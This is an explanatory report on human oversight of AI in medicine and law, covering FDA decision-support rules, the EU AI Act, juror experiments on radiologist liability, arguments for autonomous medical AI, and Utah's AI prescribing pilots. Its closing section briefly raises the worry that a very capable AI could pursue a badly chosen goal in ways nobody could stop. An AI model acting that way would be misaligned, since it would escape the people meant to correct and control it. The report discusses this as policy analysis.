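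The researchers did not find the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. If that explanation is right, civil servants can learn to avoid selective adherence, but they might return to it once memory of the scandal fades.

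The closest medical evidence is the small chest pain study, in which GPT-4's advice improved decisions about equally for the white man and the Black woman. The study couldn't have detected a gap like Kentucky's, which came mainly from differences between judges. To find such a gap, a hospital system would have to compare how often clinicians override the same advice across sites as well as across patient groups.

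## What do the law and liability rules ask of the person who decides?

Kentucky's judges may have followed the state's bail recommendations partly because the recommendations protected them from blame. Clinicians also have to consider what could happen to them if they wrongly reject an AI's advice. In the US, that depends largely on malpractice law, while device law determines whether regulators examine the software before clinicians use it. The European Union also has rules on human oversight of AI and on decisions that software makes alone.

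### Which tools escape device regulation in the US?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can be a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support from that definition, so developers can sell it without FDA's clearance or approval. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA (2026) explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

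1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests or sensors, or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

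Under the first criterion, many of the tools in earlier sections are devices, however much freedom the clinician keeps. They include software that reads mammograms, colonoscopy video, tissue slides or electrocardiograms. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyzes them is a device. Using a doctor's note that a patient has atrial fibrillation does not by itself make software a device, but finding the irregular rhythm in the tracing does.

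These rules apply to the software and its maker. They don't cover when a doctor should follow the software's advice, but they assume that the doctor has the time and knowledge to check it and uses their own judgment to decide.

### Options, directives and single recommendations

Software can meet the third criterion by giving a list of options, ranked or unranked. It generally fails if it gives a specific diagnosis or directive, because FDA regards such output as replacing the professional's judgment.

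In January 2026 FDA made an exception. It doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. This table shows some of the paired examples FDA uses to illustrate the exception.

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
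| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a report, including a diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings | Also analyzes the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for sudden back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

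In each pair, the software does much the same job, but either the data it uses or the time the clinician has is different.

The exception is hard to apply because, as National Law Review points out, FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The antibiotic example suggests that FDA may interpret this condition loosely, since several antibiotics would often be reasonable for the same infection. In another example, software that usually lists several diagnoses may show just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In practice the software would have to estimate that for each patient, and it may be wrong, as it may be when a prediction set contains only one item.

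The sepsis treatment trial by Sivaraman and colleagues also gives little support for treating a list as safer than a single recommendation.

### Why urgent advice fails the review test

The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it uses only the patient's medical record.

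The agency links this to automation bias, which it defines much as psychologists do. It argues that the bias increases in urgent situations because people can't adequately consider other information. That is plausible, though the pathology experiment with a ten-second countdown supports it only modestly.

The FDA sets no general cutoff for what counts as a time-critical decision. It treats software that predicts heart failure hospitalization from daily readings as supporting a time-critical decision, although a doctor might have days to respond.

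The guidance has changed a little. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version thought FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. FDA issued the new version on January 6, 2026, without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The new version dropped most of the language under which urgent software also failed the third criterion. On January 29, FDA reissued the guidance to delete leftover references to urgency on two pages, though several examples still cite both criteria. Whether urgent software fails one criterion or both makes little practical difference, because it has to meet all four.

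For less urgent advice, FDA recommends that developers state whom the software is for, what information it uses, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual about the patient's data. Whether software counts as a device can depend on the information it gives the doctor. In two examples, one for cancer and the other for depression, software ranks approved drugs using a database of clinical studies. The cancer software provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it meets the fourth criterion. The depression software does neither, so it is a device.

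But this criterion tests whether a doctor can check the advice, and many doctors who can check it don't, or check it badly. In the dermatology study, physicians could read the passages CORA cited and still often gave up right answers for its wrong ones. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. A test with deliberately wrong recommendations would be especially informative, but FDA doesn't specify one.

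### What may change for generative AI

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software directs or takes action and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency also acknowledges that advice may lie on a continuum between informing and directing. A continuum fits LLMs better than a strict division because a chatbot can begin by listing possibilities and become more directive during a conversation.

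The FDA is also considering a competence test for software, modeled on how the medical profession evaluates clinicians. It would combine benchmarks of the software's knowledge and safety with some confirmation in clinical use.

FDA's paper sets no new requirements, but formal guidance should follow, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency had received hundreds of comments by early November (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Meanwhile, FDA has given "breakthrough" status to two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. That status brings closer contact with the agency but isn't permission to sell.

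### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with the person more directly. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight, which covers AI that the law classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
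- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

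The AI Act names a psychological bias, automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. For example, a provider can warn radiologists about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans each of them reads in an hour.

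Awareness may not achieve much either, since teaching students about automation bias only partly protected them in Skitka's experiments.

When AI identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Adding a second person didn't help in Skitka's study, but those pairs worked together. Two people who check separately may do better, provided neither assumes the other will catch the mistake.

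These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, which include some AI for courts and emergency triage, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment published in July 2026 moved the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. AI for the listed uses that is already on the market before the new deadline has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterward, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if no one modifies them.

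The rules for medical devices may change again before they take effect. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI. On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted to remove requirements that appear in both laws, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee still wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament expects to vote in mid-December and must then negotiate with the member states.

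### When is a decision really made by a person?

EU data protection law already limits decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that the person explicitly consents to or that a contract requires. In those two cases the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data.

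An organization might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court made that harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only produced a score and the bank had made the decision. But a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, according to the German court that referred the dispute. The EU court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would escape the rule, and the bank usually couldn't explain how the agency had reached the score.

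The ruling concerned credit, and it is less clear how it applies to a hospital that uses its own tool. Suppose software ranks patients for scarce specialist appointments and staff follow the ranking in 99 of 100 cases. A patient could argue that the software made the decision, even if a person signed the letter. The hospital could answer that its staff examined every case and the ranking was nearly always right. The rate of agreement alone can't show who is correct, because staff would agree with the tool nearly every time if they reviewed carefully and it was very accurate, or if they reviewed carelessly. The hospital would need other evidence, such as how long staff spend on each case or whether they catch planted errors.

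AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticized a Commission plan to move away from this general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states later left the plan out.

### A radiologist who disagrees with the AI

A European hospital may therefore want to show that its staff don't simply follow the AI. In an American malpractice case, a clinician may instead worry about having gone against the AI's advice. The jury has to decide whether the clinician met the duty of care, and it may take that advice as evidence of what a careful clinician would have noticed.

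*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment with 282 people acting as jurors. They read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage because of the missed bleed.

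In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterward. The radiologist made the same mistake in both, and the patient suffered the same harm.

| | Jurors | Found that the radiologist failed in their duty |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, after the AI's flag | 142 | 106 (74.7%) |
| Two readings, before and after the flag | 140 | 74 (52.9%) |

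The difference is 22 percentage points, with a rough interval from 11 to 33, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after one reading. The counts give 41 percent.)

Participants may have seen the second reading as a sign of care, or the first as proof that the radiologist had formed an independent view. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the radiologist who read twice did the first reading without the AI. Participants also answered individually after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice cases settle before they reach a jury.

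Even with two readings, more than half of the jurors found against the radiologist. In earlier work by the same team, jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if the radiologist had disagreed. Co-author Grayson Baird says the result gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

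The break-even condition for beating the AI gives equal weight to rightly and wrongly rejected advice. Liability falls mainly on wrongly rejected advice, because that is where a patient suffers harm and the record shows a warning. A radiologist who rightly dismisses a false alarm isn't sued, but gets no credit for it either. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits will therefore reject less advice than would be best for patients.

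Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for a bleed, the radiologist sees no bleed on any of them, and 5 do show one. Accepting every flag would catch those 5 but give the other 95 patients needless follow-up. Some of the 95 might have a stroke caused by a clot and go without the clot-dissolving drug while doctors investigate a bleed that isn't there. Few of these stroke patients would ever learn that a false flag had delayed their treatment.

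Where an AI is right in most disagreements, as in several of the medical experiments, clinicians reject too much of its advice, and fear of a lawsuit could usefully lead them to accept more of it. That fear does most harm with tools that raise many false alarms. Juries may be more forgiving if they know about those alarms, since jurors in the team's earlier experiment were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates.

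The workflow that jurors preferred may not be the most accurate, since trials haven't established that clinicians do better when they judge a case before seeing the AI's advice. A hospital that adopts double reading to protect its radiologists would also pay for the extra time.

### The moral crumple zone

Some decision-support software falls outside device regulation because the clinician is supposed to rely on their own judgment. That makes it hard for a clinician who follows the software's bad advice to defend the mistake by saying that they relied on it.

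The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and that this protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors. Elish argues that this neglected how automation had shaped the pilots' skills and left them to take over at the worst moment.

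A hospital could create the same situation by installing an AI and expecting each radiologist to read twice as many scans. If the AI and a hurried radiologist both miss a bleed, the radiologist may be held responsible because they signed the report, even though the vendor made the sale and the hospital saved money.

The comparison with a crumple zone fits best when the person had little real chance to prevent the error. It fits the juror experiment less clearly, because there the AI was right and the radiologist rejected its warning. Blaming the person is more reasonable when they had good advice and enough time to consider it.

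One remedy is to move some responsibility to those who control the design. In October 2026, groups representing health care providers asked FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is strong for the software's general accuracy, which no individual doctor can measure, but weaker for a hospital's staffing or for a doctor who ignores an obvious sign in the patient. The providers also have an interest in limiting their own liability.

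### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and argues that they have two flaws. First, people can't do what the policies expect, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's errors or biases. Second, because the policies assume that people can, they make it acceptable to use algorithms that would otherwise look too unreliable or controversial. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

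Green's first claim is too strong as a general rule. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County and Colorado seem to have used their discretion well, probably because they had information that the algorithm lacked. The claim fits better where the person has only the same information as the software, as in most of the medical experiments with written cases, or has no time to look for more.

For the second claim to hold, it is enough that nobody has checked whether people are good overseers. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but a hospital could meet that requirement even if its doctors overrode the system mostly when it was right.

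One reply to Green is that human review has purposes other than accuracy. A patient who is refused treatment can ask a doctor for reasons, point out a mistake in the record and give information the software didn't have. Somebody also has to be held responsible for the decision, which isn't possible with software. On this view, review can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the average error rate, because it treats the patient as someone entitled to an explanation and a response.

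This reply is persuasive about appeals. A patient who contests a decision often brings new facts, and that is when people are most likely to improve on an algorithm. The reply gives less support to routine approval of every case, which the patient may never know about. It also depends on the reviewer having the authority and time to change the result. Otherwise the patient gets a conversation but no real chance of a different decision, and the reviewer takes the blame for a result they had little power to change.

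Green would keep people in these decisions but require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. For a diagnostic tool, the evidence could come from a trial that gives clinicians a realistic mix of right and wrong advice and measures how often they reject each.

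Such trials would be expensive, because a good tool makes few errors to test people on. A strict rule could therefore delay tools that would help patients, especially where clinicians make many mistakes without AI. A regulator could reduce the delay by letting hospitals introduce low-risk tools before a trial, while requiring the hospitals to measure overrides from the start.

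## Should people keep the final decision where AI alone does better?

Green would make agencies show that human oversight works before they rely on it. A 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA goes further and argues that oversight will often make care worse. Its authors are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal Khosla, who runs an online clinic company. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI alone is likely to do better than physicians, with or without AI, at five cognitive tasks:

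- getting the relevant information from the patient
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

### The case against the human last word

The argument has two premises. The first is that generative AI already matches or beats physicians at these tasks, and its lead will probably grow as AI improves and physicians who depend on it lose skill. The second is that when AI alone consistently does better than people alone, it also does better than people and AI together, as happened in the pooled experiments. The conclusion is that a physician who can overrule the AI will tend to make its decisions worse.

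In Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), an interview, Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. Such an AI would make two errors in 2,000 cases. If a physician corrected half of its errors, that would be one correction, and wrongly overriding just one of the 1,998 right answers would cancel the benefit. If the AI were right only 90 percent of the time, it would make 200 errors. A physician who corrected half of those could wrongly override up to 100 of the 1,800 right answers, or one in 18, before the results became worse than the AI's alone.

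According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay makes exceptions for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians and the two work best together, and for physical procedures such as surgery, which still need people. For cognitive tasks, it forecasts that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

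Two of the authors could profit if that happens. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to look closely at how they chose their evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong. The table shows some of that evidence, as reported by epocrates and by Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

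| Measure | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaint, rated favorably in simulated consultations | 97% | 50% |
| Taking a medical history, rated favorably in simulated consultations | 85% | 50% |
| Appropriate treatment in simulated consultations | 90% | 37% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first in complex cases | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of those cases |
| Median time for patients with type 2 diabetes to reach the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

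The first three rows come from tests of AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis and treatment, and the fourth comes from a test of OpenAI's o3. A Microsoft system also made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians in a set of 56 difficult cases, but those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Only the insulin trial measured care that real patients received.

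Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they cite the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone did much better than physicians who used it. It is fair to treat old results this way when judging AI's ability, because if an old model beat physicians, a newer one should too, whereas an old model's failure is weak evidence about its successors. But the GPT-4 trial is also weak evidence of how well physicians would work with a much better model, particularly since physicians in later trials used AI more successfully.

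A more ambitious study tested MIRA, an AI agent that works inside electronic health records. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes how MIRA's developers recreated more than 500 past cases in a simulated emergency department. MIRA questioned virtual patients, whose answers came from the original records, and could choose among more than 85,000 actions, such as ordering a scan, prescribing a drug or admitting the patient. Physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same options. In those cases, MIRA gave the right diagnosis 87.8 percent of the time and the physicians 78.1 percent, a difference of about 30 cases.

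Outside experts commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that MIRA's lead over the physicians came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis. The gap was smallest for pneumonia and urinary tract infections, where both did worst. MIRA also ordered about twice as many blood tests, which could explain part of its higher accuracy. Another expert warned that its underlying models might have seen research based on the same patient records during training. But those were OpenAI models from 2024, and today's best models are much stronger and would probably score higher.

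### Does a higher score justify removing the physician?

Even if current AI beats physicians on all these tests, the essay's conclusion holds only if there is no better way to involve physicians than letting them overrule any answer for any reason, which is how most of the pooled experiments worked. A hospital could instead let the AI decide most cases and allow physicians to intervene only for specified dangers, such as an allergy missing from the record. The 99.9 percent example also treats all errors as equally harmful. If correcting an error saves a life and each wrong override leads only to a repeated blood test, a physician could make many wrong overrides and still do more good than harm.

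An AI can also do better on average while some cases still need a physician. MIRA's overall lead would be a poor reason to let it handle pneumonia without one, because it was barely ahead there. Emanuel and colleagues apply this reasoning to radiology as a whole, but it applies equally within a specialty. A hospital would need results for each condition and group of patients before it removed any physicians.

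The most common objection to the essay is that the tests weren't real medicine. Cardiologist Eric Topol called its claim "unproven" for this reason. Adam Rodman, who co-authored the study of o1 on real emergency records, makes a similar point about his own results in an article by Narang (2026). Good diagnosis on real data doesn't mean using the model will improve care, since emergency doctors must often decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go before they know the diagnosis.

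In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji compares the essay's evidence with decades of efforts to improve hospital quality, in which better scores on measurable steps often did not improve patients' health. His main example is the Kenyan trial, where notes improved but treatment failure did not. The trial is a weak example because it was too small to rule out a useful benefit. It also tested advice that officers often left unused, so Emanuel could cite it as a case of people wasting the AI's advice.

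According to Xing, doctors produced more practical and cost-effective care plans than AMIE in an earlier study with real patients. The later AMIE study, published in the same issue as MIRA's, returned to simulated consultations, and AMIE again matched or beat physicians.

Emanuel agrees that AI needs testing in real care, and blames the shortage of such tests on a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. Regulators want evidence before they allow autonomous care, and researchers need permission to produce it. This difficulty is a reason to run careful trials, but it doesn't make up for the missing ones.

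The essay also draws on chess, where by 2017 computers alone could beat the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the board, and every player wants to win. A medical AI depends on people for its facts, and two patients with the same disease may want different things.

### Someone still has to gather the facts

A written case gives the AI the important facts in clear language. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people have to supply those facts. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), except for a comparison group, who used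 whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

| | LLMs alone | People using the LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with an LLM did no better than the comparison group on either question. They often left out important details, and when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, many didn't include it in their answer. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these problems, which is a reason to be cautious about MIRA's virtual patients.

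Participants had the final say in this trial, so Emanuel could reply, and would be partly right, that it is one more case of people misusing good advice. But even without a physician, an autonomous AI for the public would still be advising patients, who choose what to tell it and whether to follow its instructions. The physician may have been making that advice work by asking again about a symptom or explaining why a test can't wait.

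Newer models that ask better questions might close much of this gap, and the trial's participants were imagining an illness they didn't have. So the result supports testing AI with the people who will use it, and perhaps having a nurse examine the patient and enter the findings. It is not a reason to have a physician approve the decision once the AI has all the facts. Having a physician approve every decision is useful only where physicians regularly learn things the AI is never told, and where their overrides are right more often than wrong.

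### One error can reach many patients

A flaw in a widely used model can affect many more patients at once than a careless physician can. Suppose an update makes a model recommend the wrong dose for one patient in 500. A physician who approves 1,000 of its prescriptions a year would see about two of these errors. They might miss both because the model is usually right, and even if they caught both, they would have little reason to suspect a pattern. An auditor who checked a random 10 percent of 100,000 prescriptions would see about 20 errors.

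Central monitoring is therefore better at finding that kind of flaw, but usually only after some patients have taken the wrong dose. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, which a doctor can stop. If one overdose of a drug could kill, something has to check the dose before the patient takes it. A fixed upper limit in the software may do this more reliably than a physician who approves hundreds of prescriptions a day.

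An AI can also become less accurate when its patients change, for instance when a new disease appears or a hospital in another country adopts it. Midhun Parakkal Unni, a researcher in AI for health, told Science Media Centre UK that it isn't obvious how LLMs behave in situations unlike those they have seen before. The physician Rajiva Gupta argues in a Hindustan Times opinion article, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, that India should expand AI's clinical tasks only after testing on Indian patients. This risk is a reason for local testing, repeated checks and sending unusual cases to a clinician, but not for requiring human approval of every ordinary case.

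But monitoring requires people who can recognize a wrong answer. If the AI handles all the ordinary cases, clinicians may lose the skill to judge a random sample of its work or to treat the cases it passes on. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will still need skilled doctors for power outages and cyberattacks, but a hospital that relies on checking samples of the AI's work would need them all the time.

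### What the professional bodies defend

The American College of Physicians says AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making" and shouldn't replace physicians' decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence" to make the same point. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. In reply to the essay, Whyte said that performing a diagnostic test isn't in itself the practice of medicine. Both organizations have an interest in the outcome too, since they represent physicians, whose work AI might take over.

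Whyte asks what patients would accept. If many would refuse, that supports letting patients ask for a human, but not requiring one for those who prefer the AI. His other point is more useful, because a more accurate diagnosis doesn't settle what to do about it. A framework the AMA published that week with the Digital Medicine Society says physicians remain responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals".

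For a man of 75 with a slow-growing prostate cancer, surgery would lower his risk of dying from it but might leave him incontinent, and he may die of something else first. An AI might estimate each of these probabilities better than any doctor, but the estimates wouldn't determine how much risk of death he would accept to avoid incontinence. In such cases, the patient should decide. If he is unconscious, his family or a clinician may have to decide from what they know of his wishes.

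This is the best argument for having a person decide in every case, but it supports leaving the choice to the patient, and physicians don't always know what their patients want. An AI with unlimited time might be better at finding out. The argument is also weak where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as the right antibiotic for a kidney infection.

Accountability requires a clearly responsible organization, a record of how the decision was made, and an appeal to a person with the power to change it, but not a physician's signature on every decision. Software can't be held responsible for harm, but a company can be liable for its product even if no employee approved the particular decision, and an injured patient may have a better chance of compensation from an insured company than from one doctor. Emanuel expects the public to be less forgiving of deaths caused by AI than of deaths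 caused by doctors, which should make companies careful.

### Where AI already acts within limits

AI already makes some medical decisions without a person approving each one. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A clinic's staff photograph the patient's retinas, and without a physician interpreting the images, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends retesting in 12 months.

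*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Its sensitivity was 87.2 percent, meaning it missed about one in eight people with the disease, and its specificity was 90.7 percent. Whether that is good enough depends on the alternative, because many people with diabetes never have the eye exam. In a later randomized trial with 164 young people, all those offered AI screening during a clinic visit completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22 percent of those referred to a specialist (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024). Much of this benefit came from testing on the spot, which was possible because nobody had to wait for a specialist.

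The FDA has since authorized other retinal systems. In July 2026, Medicare proposed moving retinal AI and some other medical software to a new payment track in 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

In 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, AI software that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the target and the limits, and the AI works toward that target. It can also withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. The 2023 trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite tested the same approach with a voice assistant. Patients reached the right dose sooner, probably because software can adjust a dose every few days while a patient may wait weeks for an appointment. But the trial had only 32 participants and lasted eight weeks, so it was too small and short to detect rare dangerous overdoses.

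### Prescriptions without a prescriber in Utah

Utah is testing how to reduce physicians' control gradually. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI there to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The AI can't prescribe controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third, a physician checks only a random sample.

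In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the program. They had learned of it only after the agreement, and they argued that each renewal requires a new judgment about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The state refused, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. This response addressed the concern about the first phase but not the later ones.

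Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. For the others, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician supported 97 percent of the recommended renewals. In every 1,000 requests, then, the AI would have issued about 22 renewals that neither physician supported. It also referred about 87 requests that physicians thought it could have handled.

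These figures don't show that the AI was right 97 percent of the time. The physicians worked for Doctronic and saw the AI's recommendation, so automation bias may have made them more likely to agree with it. The second physician reviewed only the disagreements, so that review could raise the rate of support but not lower it. Utah has started an independent review. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

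Doctronic was still in the first phase in August. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026 and wouldn't renew automatically. The state has removed two drugs from the list and made the second phase harder to reach by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs instead of 250 in total. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the program.

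On October 5 the state went further and let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, physicians must approve each prescription before it is issued. To move past this stage, the AI's decisions must match the physicians' at least 95 percent of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a reason the patient must not have the drug.

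Both tests have limits. If only 10 of the first 100 patients have a hard stop, an AI that misses a quarter of hard stops would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching all ten. The agreement test treats the physicians' answers as correct, so it would fail an AI that disagreed with them in 10 percent of cases and was right each time. Utah can use this test to show that an AI is about as good as its reviewers, but it would have to track patients' outcomes to find out whether the AI is better, as Emanuel and colleagues predict.

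Utah requires each company to carry malpractice insurance or insure itself, and patients keep the right to sue. Each prescription carries the name of a physician, who in the later phases may never have seen it. Michelle Mello, a legal scholar quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, finds Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability for errors. Federal law is also unsettled. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts think the AI needs the FDA's permission. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for that permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

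### Should AI be limited to giving advice?

A more general safety argument for keeping AI as an adviser doesn't depend on whether people are more accurate. The Singularity Institute worried that a very capable AI might pursue a badly chosen goal in ways nobody could stop. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, answered that developers could build a "tool AI" instead. It would calculate which action best served a goal, then show a person that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. An "agent AI" would also carry out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it displays a route and the driver decides whether to take it.

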